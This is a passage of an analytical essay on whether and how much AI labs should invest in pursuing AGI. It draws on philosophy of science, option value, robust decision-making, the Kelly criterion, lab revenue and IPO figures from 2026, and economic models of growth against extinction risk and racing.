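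Laudan, who distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, suggested a sign of promise that is easier to observe, the rate at which a research tradition solves problems. He thought it was always rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate, even if a rival had solved more problems in total. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century, most chemists explained reactions by the affinities of different substances for one another, a theory with a century of successes. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios by weight, which gave chemists much new work.

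By Laudan's rule, neural networks are well worth working on, because no other approach to AI has a measure of ability that doubles every few months. But Fischer raises several difficulties with the rule, all of which apply here. It assumes that the present rate of progress will continue, which sceptics about scaling doubt. It also does not specify the period over which to measure the rate. Someone who had measured the progress of neural networks from 1969 to 1979 would have dropped them. Duerr and Fischer add that a line of research can be slow because few people work on it. Since the labs put most of their money into neural networks, slow progress on other approaches is weak evidence of how they would do with similar funding.

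Particle physics has a close parallel to the labs' argument for building ever larger models. After the discovery of the Higgs boson, many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find more new particles, because the mass of the Higgs seemed to require implausibly finely tuned constants unless there was something new at nearby energies. More than a decade of searching has found nothing conclusive. Physicists now propose a collider 91 kilometres around, which would cost at least $30 billion. Fischer argues that the poor recent record isn't enough to reject the proposal, because the new machine would reach energies that nobody has explored. A lab can make the same argument for a larger model. In both cases, a disappointing period doesn't refute the project, but supporters can no longer cite the rate of progress and need some other reason to expect a discovery.

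Judgments of a plan's promise may also be informative only for the near future. Fischer discusses work by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, who looked at studies comparing reviewers' scores for research proposals and manuscripts with how the work turned out. Shaw found that reviewers could predict success to some degree for up to five years, but not beyond. If this carries over to AI, outsiders can sensibly assess a plan to build a better coding agent by 2028, but should put little trust in anyone's assessment, including a lab's, of a plan expected to succeed in the 2040s.

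The value of a success can be hard to predict. The Higgs boson was found much as predicted, and many physicists were disappointed because it gave no hint of anything beyond the existing theory. The payoff of 50 is uncertain in the same way. Winning at chess was once a major goal for AI researchers, but it seemed much less important after Deep Blue had done it. Fischer reports a proposal by Szymon Miłkoś that researchers record and publish their private reasons for thinking a project worthwhile, so that others can examine them. For a lab, this would mean publishing its own estimates of p and the payoff before it spends the money.

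All this supports having someone pursue AGI, but each lab needs a reason to pursue it itself. Fischer distinguishes what is worth pursuing for a research community from what is worth pursuing for one of its members. A community should explore many ideas, including some long shots. But the first lab to try an approach learns much more than the fifth lab that spends the same amount repeating it.

### Trials and option value

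A lab can start pursuing AGI on a small scale, then continue or stop after learning more. The value of having that choice is called option value, and it can justify starting a project that would be a bad bet if the lab had to commit all the money upfront.

Suppose the probability of success is 1%. Committing fully at the start is then worth

0.01 × 50 − 1 = −0.5

Now suppose that a pilot project costing 0.1 would reveal whether AGI is reachable. The lab goes on to spend the full amount only if the answer is yes. There is a 1% chance of this, and it brings a net gain of 49. The plan is worth

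0.01 × 49 − 0.1 = +0.39

The pilot turns a bad bet into a good one without raising the odds of success. All the improvement comes from the 99% of cases in which the lab saves its money.

A pilot whose result is always "continue" has no such effect. The lab pays for the pilot and then commits fully whatever the truth is, so the plan is worth

−0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6

and the lab would have done better to skip the pilot.

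Even a rather unreliable pilot can be worth running. If it never misses a reachable goal but gives a false "continue" for an unreachable one with probability f, the plan is worth 0.39 − 0.99f, which is positive as long as f is below about 39%. Repeating the pilot is more dangerous. Feyerabend asked why not wait a little longer, and in this example each further pilot adds 0.1 to the spending. A lab that responds to each failure by running another pilot will have spent 0.5 after five failures, more than the 0.49 that the chance of success was worth to begin with.

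Defenders of the labs often appeal to option value. They say that each model is a trial for the next one and that investors can stop at any time. This defence is sound if the trials can fail. Scientists run pilot studies to find out whether a method works and what it will cost before they pay for the full experiment. But Fischer notes that feasibility studies for very large projects are also used to make the case for building them, and a study written for that purpose may never lead anyone to reject the project. On the call in July 2024, the Barclays analyst also asked Pichai whether AI was close to a wall, because developers might run out of new training data. Pichai answered that other improvements could sustain constant progress, "regardless of how that plays out". He may have been right, and developments over the next two years favoured his view. But if the answer to the analyst's question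 made no difference to Google's spending, then the scaling experiments were not serving as a pilot for that spending, and Google could not claim option value from them.

The best trials teach something whether they succeed or fail, as physicists expected of the search for the Higgs boson. If the boson had not appeared, some other new phenomenon would have had to take its place, because otherwise the theory's probabilities for the possible results of a collision would not have added up to one. A failed search would therefore have given physicists an answer that helped them decide whether to go on. A failed attempt at AGI may leave a useful product behind, but without such an answer it doesn't help anyone make that decision.

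For a lab, such a trial could test whether skill learned on problems that a computer can grade carries over to other work. If the gap in performance between the two kinds of work did not narrow over two generations of models, that would count against the method, regardless of how much revenue the models brought in.

### Plans for many futures

Since the 1990s, policy analysts have developed methods for decisions under deep uncertainty. Some of the groundwork came from an argument at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their computer simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth, and critics of AGI programmes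 make much the same complaint today.

The later answer was to use models to test plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) set out the best-known version, robust decision-making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in a very large number of plausible futures, instead of choosing the best plan for the likeliest one. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does tolerably in most of the futures, even if it is the best plan in none. Such plans are usually adaptive, with some actions to take now, some signs to watch for, and a response prepared for each sign. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) described the purpose as better decisions instead of better predictions.

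*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for cleaner technology. Many quantities in their model had no agreed value, so they assembled 1,611 combinations of plausible values and measured the regret of each policy under different conditions. Neither policy was always best. The combination did better than the tax alone if buyers differed in what they wanted and if clean technology became cheaper, or better understood, as more people adopted it. Two officials who disagreed about the climate could both use this result because it identified the facts on which their choice depended.

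We can apply the same approach on a small scale to the invented AGI programme. The table gives the regret of four plans in three futures, assuming that the trials cost 0.1 and are always accurate.

| Plan | AGI is reachable and beneficial | AGI is unreachable | AGI is reachable and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fully | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Abstain | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Test whether it is reachable, then decide | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
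| Test whether it is reachable and safe, then decide | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last plan is never the best, but it is always within 0.1 of the best. That small gap depends entirely on the quality of the tests. If the safety test could miss a danger even once in a thousand uses, the plan's largest possible regret would be back at 100.1, and a strict follower of minimax regret would abstain. Lempert's approach is less rigid. An analyst using it would look for what the futures with missed dangers had in common, and check whether slower deployment or a second test would make the plan perform acceptably in more of them.

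Mogensen and Thorstad raise the deeper worry that robustness may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. To say that a plan does well in most futures, an analyst has to count the futures or weight them somehow. In the table, committing fully goes badly wrong in one future out of three. If somebody split the harmful future into nine, each with a different kind of harm, the same plan would go badly wrong in nine futures out of eleven, although nothing about the world would have changed. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may have an answer, but it is a real difficulty when applying the method to AGI, because people on each side can easily think of more futures that favour their view. An analyst can at least publish the list, so that critics can add missing futures and see whether the plan still does well.

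## How much money to stake

A programme that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of paying 50 is an attractive bet for a company with 100 to spend, but a company with only 1 would face a 90% chance of bankruptcy. The net expected value is 4 in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much of its money a lab should stake. Option value can justify a small trial, but it doesn't determine the size of the full commitment either.

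### The Kelly formula

Suppose a player can stake any share of their money on heads each time a fair coin is tossed. Heads earns a profit of two dollars for every dollar staked, and tails loses the stake. Each dollar staked gains 50 cents on average, so a player who cares only about expected value should stake everything on every toss. After ten tosses, such players would have about 58 times their starting money on average. But only one player in 1,024 would win every toss and end with 59,049 times the starting sum, while the other 1,023 would have nothing.

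In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake if the aim is to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Let p be the probability of winning, q = 1 − p the probability of losing, b the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and f the share of the player's funds staked each time. A win multiplies the funds by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies them by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate is

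p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

This is greatest when pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f), which simplifies to

f = p − q/b

In the coin game p is 0.5 and b is 2, so the player should stake 0.5 − 0.25, or a quarter of their funds.

| Share staked on each toss | A win multiplies funds by | A loss multiplies funds by | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.875 | 4.6% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.1% |
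| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.25 | −21% |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | Ruin at the first loss |

Although every toss is a favourable bet, the player who stakes 75% will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. Staking half of what Kelly recommends still gives about three-quarters of the growth, while staking double gives none, so it is safer to stake too little than too much.

For a programme that costs 1 and pays 50, the profit b is 49. At a 10% chance of success, the formula gives a stake of about 8% of one's funds, and at the break-even chance of 2% it gives zero. A larger prize makes little difference, because f approaches p as b grows but never exceeds it. Even an infinite prize at a 10% chance would justify staking only a tenth of one's funds, whereas Pascal's wager puts no such limit on the stake.

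The formula fits a lab's decision imperfectly. Kelly's argument is about a long series of bets, and a lab may get only one or two very large ones. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that even in a long series, the formula suits only people with a particular attitude to risk. The formula also requires the true odds, which nobody knows for AGI. A player in the coin game who wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 70% would stake 55% and lose nearly 3% a toss. A lab that buys more computing power may also improve its chance of being first, whereas a larger stake doesn't change the odds of a coin toss. And a failed AI investment leaves assets, such as a data centre the owner can rent out.

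Unlike a gambler at the table, a company can also promise money it does not have. It signs contracts for future computing power and expects future customers to pay for it. The stake can then be several times the company's funds, and the company may be bound to it long before anyone knows the result.

### Amodei's compute problem

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about this kind of contract in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had said he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could get.

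Amodei answered with an example. It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a lab has to decide early in 2026 how much capacity it wants at the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If a lab in that position expects tenfold growth to continue and orders capacity costing $1 trillion a year, the result depends on how fast revenue actually grows.

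| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against the yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The company goes bankrupt despite fivefold growth for two years, which would be a great success for almost any other business. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would not save a company that had ordered $1 trillion of capacity. That may be too pessimistic, since lenders might help a company with such sales through one bad year. But he was imagining a commitment of $1 trillion a year for five years, and nobody would lend $750 billion a year to cover the shortfall in the second row.

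He said he was therefore buying enough to do well in strong scenarios but not enough for the full tenfold growth, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts this with the plans of the largest technology companies, which had just announced much higher spending for the year than investors expected. Amodei suspected that some of his competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet".

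Patel found it hard to reconcile this caution with a belief that AGI was close. Amodei explained that he was uncertain about two separate delays. He was 90% confident that the technology would arrive within ten years and had a hunch that it would take one or two. He was less sure how soon revenue would follow, and gave a range of one to five years. An AI system might invent a cure quickly, but somebody still has to test the drug, get it approved and manufacture it. Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that the technology will arrive on schedule and thinks there is an even chance that revenue will then follow in time to pay the bills. An order that depends on both has only a 45% chance of paying for itself, so the buyer can be right to refuse it despite being confident about AGI.

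Patel replied that a real country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. He thought Amodei's decision made sense, but mainly because the geniuses still seemed a long way off. This is a fair challenge, since the owner of a more capable system depends less on slow customers. Caution about revenue therefore suggests either some doubt about the date or a system less capable than "country of geniuses" implies. But a company could still go bankrupt if its bills fell due before the geniuses had earned anything.

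Amodei also pointed out that the industry was buying roughly as much capacity as his belief implied. He estimated that the industry would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure would triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. A single company can buy less capacity without contradicting its forecast if it expects others to build the rest.

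By the same reasoning, a lab's profit in a given year mostly reflects how demand compared with a forecast the lab made a year or two earlier. In Amodei's simplified model, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power, uses half of it to serve customers and half for research, and takes in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, it takes in $75 billion, loses $25 billion and has spare computing power for research. If they want more than expected, less computing power is left for research and profits rise.

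### Altman's case for buying more

Sam Altman has argued the opposite in interviews this year, saying that OpenAI's large purchases of computing power, which critics called reckless, turned out to be too small. His argument is stronger than it may sound, because the delay that makes overbuying dangerous also makes shortages hard to fix. A lab that runs out of capacity has to wait a year or more for a new data centre, and a competitor with spare capacity can take its customers in the meantime.

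However, a shortage shows only that the last order was too small, and the next one could still be too large. A player who stakes a quarter of their money in the coin game and wins would have made more by staking all of it, but that is no reason to stake everything on the next toss.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought the rate to about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter, so revenue grew even faster than the path Amodei had considered too risky to plan for. Anthropic had to pay more for short-term computing capacity, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Altman could reasonably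 cite this as evidence that Anthropic had bought too little capacity.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) reprints a *Guardian* report, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below the company's forecast for the quarter. The report attributes this mainly to a weak reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

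An earlier report of a shortfall is harder to interpret. In October the *Financial Times* described documents in which OpenAI told investors that its revenue was approaching $50 billion a year, about $20 billion less than previously reported. *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026) treats what seems to be the same news as a $20 billion cut in expected 2026 revenue and a sign of weak demand. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the gap to different ways of counting. The December figure is better evidence because it compares revenue with a forecast for the same period.

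Amodei also described a shortfall of a fifth when he said that $800 billion of revenue could not support $1 trillion of computing power. OpenAI missed its forecast by nearly that much and is still in business because investors cover part of its costs. A company funded this way can survive a bad forecast for as long as investors keep funding it. According to Blake, the *Financial Times* also reported internal projections that OpenAI would spend about $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030.

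| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at an annual rate | About $68 billion (July–September) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Recent growth | More than twelvefold in a year, but slowing | None since September |
| Spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing power | $750 billion through 2030, for computing power |
| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |

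The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), a weaker source than a company filing, and the two companies may count revenue and commitments differently. Still, Anthropic, the lab known for caution, seems to have committed at least as much as its rival. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Amodei had ruled out buying trillions of dollars' worth of capacity, not hundreds of billions, and $895 billion is less than a fifth of the $5 trillion in his example.

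Only $70 billion of Anthropic's total is due before September 2027. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as showing $131 billion on hand, so Anthropic can pay the $70 billion even if it stops growing. The remaining $825 billion is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would have to pay even if it chose to slow down, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model.

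Investors nevertheless bought the shares. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million of them at $83 each, about $81.3 billion in total. About $79 billion went to the company, before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on 19 November, the first day of trading. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) says the shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. The listing was the largest in history by initial proceeds, ahead of SpaceX's in June, which raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares.

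The largest technology companies, which own many of the data centres that AI labs rent, also spent more than they had planned. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their own forecasts of capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers.

| Company | Expected for 2026, as of January | Expected for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
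| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. This total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and much of the AI spending would make sense for a company with no interest in AGI.

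### The bubble argument and the reply from demand

In a bubble, investors pay far more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, often because they expect to sell it to someone else at a higher price. The case that AI is in a bubble starts with how much companies are spending. If the four companies' computers and buildings last five years on average, each year's spending of $730 billion has to bring in $146 billion a year, after running costs, to be recovered. After five years of spending at that rate, the companies would need $730 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of roughly $118 billion a year. That comparison is too harsh, because cloud companies have many other customers and buildings outlast computers, but it shows how much sales would have to grow to recover the spending.

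Amazon already shows the strain. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, its worst one-day fall ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

Anthropic is also committed to paying for its computing power, while its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC, reports that a group of technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26 billion into the listing, almost a third of the total. Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. When a supplier funds a customer's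 purchases, the sales are real, but they are weaker evidence that anyone else wants what the customer makes.

In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) argues that the listing makes sense only to someone who believes that Anthropic is about to win a race to build a "godlike super intelligence". He compares this belief to a religious cult's expectation of the rapture. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing partly supports him, since it describes the core business plan as AI that improves AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. But a high share price could be justified without a single winner if Anthropic's revenue, which has grown twelvefold in a year, kept growing at even a fraction of that rate.

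Defenders of the spending mostly point to demand. Microsoft's cloud service grew by 48% in a year, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Chittum reports that Microsoft's capital spending was lower than analysts predicted, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Data centres that customers fill as soon as they open differ from the houses left empty in a property bubble.

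Anthropic's operating loss was also only about 3% of its revenue. Its overall loss was $104 billion over nine months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), but this is poor evidence of a bubble because most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe, and this increase counts as a loss in the accounts even though no cash leaves the company.

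Current demand is good evidence that the capacity built so far was not wasted. It is weaker evidence about capacity that will open in 2028, because customers may want less by then or switch to cheaper models. The evidence is also weaker if many of the customers are AI developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money. The growth figures don't show what share of cloud revenue comes from businesses that pay out of their own earnings, so an outsider can't use them to judge how serious this problem is.

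### What a crash or a boom would show

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing, which had built a network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The engineers had been right that fibre could carry the world's communications, and the cables stayed in use. Investors had overestimated the growth rate, which is the mistake Amodei fears.

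An AI crash could likewise happen for reasons that have little to do with whether AGI is reachable. Interest rates could rise until developers can't afford to borrow for data centres, or the labs could lose customers to cheap Chinese models. A crash could happen even if one company built AGI, because a competitor might release an equally good system for free. The fall in share prices after the news about OpenAI's revenue in December is similarly hard to interpret, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced awkward questions in the Senate the day before.

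A boom would be just as ambiguous, because profits are weak evidence that a lab's methods lead to AGI. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a crash in the next few years is 40% if present methods lead to AGI and 60% if they do not. By Bayes' rule, a crash would divide the odds in favour of those methods by 1.5, and no crash would multiply them by 1.5. Either outcome would be much weaker evidence than a model learning a bookkeeper's job or repeatedly failing to.

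Another problem with share prices is that they combine several beliefs in one number. At $97 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. That could reflect a 10% chance of a business worth $17 trillion, a 50% chance of one worth $3.4 trillion, or confidence that Anthropic will be a very successful software company but never build AGI.

Amodei told Patel he found it hard to see how AI would not bring in trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. If the industry's revenue is still in the hundreds of billions by then, that forecast will have failed, regardless of what the models can do.

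A crash would make the claim about methods harder to test, because labs that lost their funding could no longer train the larger models that were supposed to succeed. Supporters of the labs could then say the money ran out too soon, as supporters of Cyc said it needed more rules.

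## Who bears the losses

Investors who lose money in a crash at least chose to buy the shares. An AGI programme can also harm people who never invested in it, and some of those harms would arise only if it succeeded. Betting on AGI may therefore be rational for a lab but irrational for society.

Take again the programme that costs a lab 1 and has a 10% chance of paying it 50. Suppose that success would also bring everyone else 200 in cheaper services and better medicine. There is also a chance h of a disaster that costs 1,000 in total. The lab's owners can lose only what they own, say 10, and other people bear the remaining 990. The expected values are

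for the lab: 0.1 × 50 − 1 − 10h

for everyone, including the lab: 0.1 × 250 − 1 − 1,000h

The lab breaks even when h, the chance of disaster, is 40%, and the world as a whole breaks even at 2.4%. If h lies between those figures, a lab that counts only its own gains and losses will go ahead with a project that leaves the world worse off on average.

If there were no risk of disaster, the lab in this example might make the opposite mistake and turn down projects that are worth doing, because it keeps only a fifth of the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

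Competition widens the gap between private and social interest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab improves its chance of the prize by arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served the three labs' joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Even that rule is not designed for the benefit of customers or anyone else outside the labs, so society might want a different pace.

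### Gains and losses in three outcomes

| Outcome | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The labs fail to build AGI | Customers with useful software, suppliers, anyone who buys data centres cheaply | Shareholders, lenders, savers whose pension funds hold the shares |
| AGI works as intended | The labs' owners, consumers, patients | Workers whose jobs it does, owners of companies it displaces |
| AGI works and goes badly | Perhaps the few people who control it, perhaps nobody | Everyone, including people who never used it and people not yet born |

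In the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei predicted a century's worth of scientific and medical progress if the world gets through the transition. He also said he was about as worried about jobs as a year earlier, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He had meant that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The interviewer noted that $285 billion in market value vanished overnight soon after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a product that threatened established software companies.

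Governments could compensate workers by taxing those who gain, and Amodei has suggested a tax on AI use, but nobody could compensate the victims of the worst outcome.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

How much risk of extinction should a society accept in return for faster growth? The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who cares about everyone and has to decide whether to adopt a powerful AI. If the planner adopts it, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows faster, and people may also live longer. Adoption is worthwhile if

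U(g₀, m₀) < (1 − δ) × U(g₁, m₁)

where U is total welfare, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and m is the share of people who die each year. The subscript 0 marks the world without the AI and 1 the world with it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ\* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g₁, m₁)

To calculate welfare, Jones needs to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. A person who consumes c in a year gets utility

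u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 in American estimates and average consumption is about $40,000.

When γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's assumptions give

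U(g, m) = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The first term is the value of being alive, and the second is a deduction for not being infinitely rich. Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1% a year, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the deduction shrinks to about 8 and welfare rises to about 342. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption would remove the deduction but raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%.

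Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI also halved mortality, so that life expectancy rose from 100 to 200 years, the first term would grow from 350 to 467 and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Jones's results for three levels of risk aversion are as follows:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
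|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer the lower rows.

Jones also observes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones. If γ is 2 and growth is 10%, his formula implies that someone living on half the average American's consumption would accept a risk of up to 10%, while someone on twice the average would accept only 2.4%. A single planner has to average over people who would reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept.

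In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases in the extended model.

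### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher acceptable risks by counting only people who are alive now and assuming that AI would largely defeat ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

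(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Let p be the initial chance of catastrophe, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly mortality before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best delay in years is

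t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19%. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is about four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because people would die of ordinary causes faster than the risk declined.

Counting future generations can reverse the advice. About 170,000 people die every day, so a ten-year delay could mean about 620 million deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of about 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, far fewer than could die because of the delay. But if humanity's survival would allow another trillion people to live, the same reduction would add an average of ten billion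 lives. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he has left this view for future work, "which might never get done".

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström criticises him for leaving out future people and calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so narrow self-interest should lead him to prefer an earlier launch than a young person would.

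Giving weight to the future does not always favour caution, however. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the argument for delay and disputes that utilitarians must accept it. In Jones's model, putting much more weight on the future, with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

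People alive today also have conflicting interests. Suppose AI adds 20 years to each life. Someone with 5 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

A lab leader's wish to stay alive is a poor safeguard for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

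### "Someone less careful will"

A lab may accept all of this and still reply that stopping would not remove the danger, because someone less careful would build AGI instead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but sets out the strategic case for it in a payoff table, which applies to two labs as well as to two states. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

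| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

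Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because a hurried race makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because a small lead may not let the winner dominate and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only barely true, because A still does better by racing if B races, and no worse if B holds back. A would do better by holding back when B does only if the payoff from racing alone fell below 3.

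Verification can achieve that even with the original numbers. Suppose two labs agree to hold back and inspectors catch a secret race with probability d. If they catch one, the other lab starts racing too and both get 2. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d

which is less than 3 if d is above one half. Each lab's best reply to restraint is now restraint. Two problems remain. A lab that expects its rival to race anyway should still race, so each needs some reason to trust that the other will take part. And if inspections cost each lab more than 1, neither gains from the agreement.

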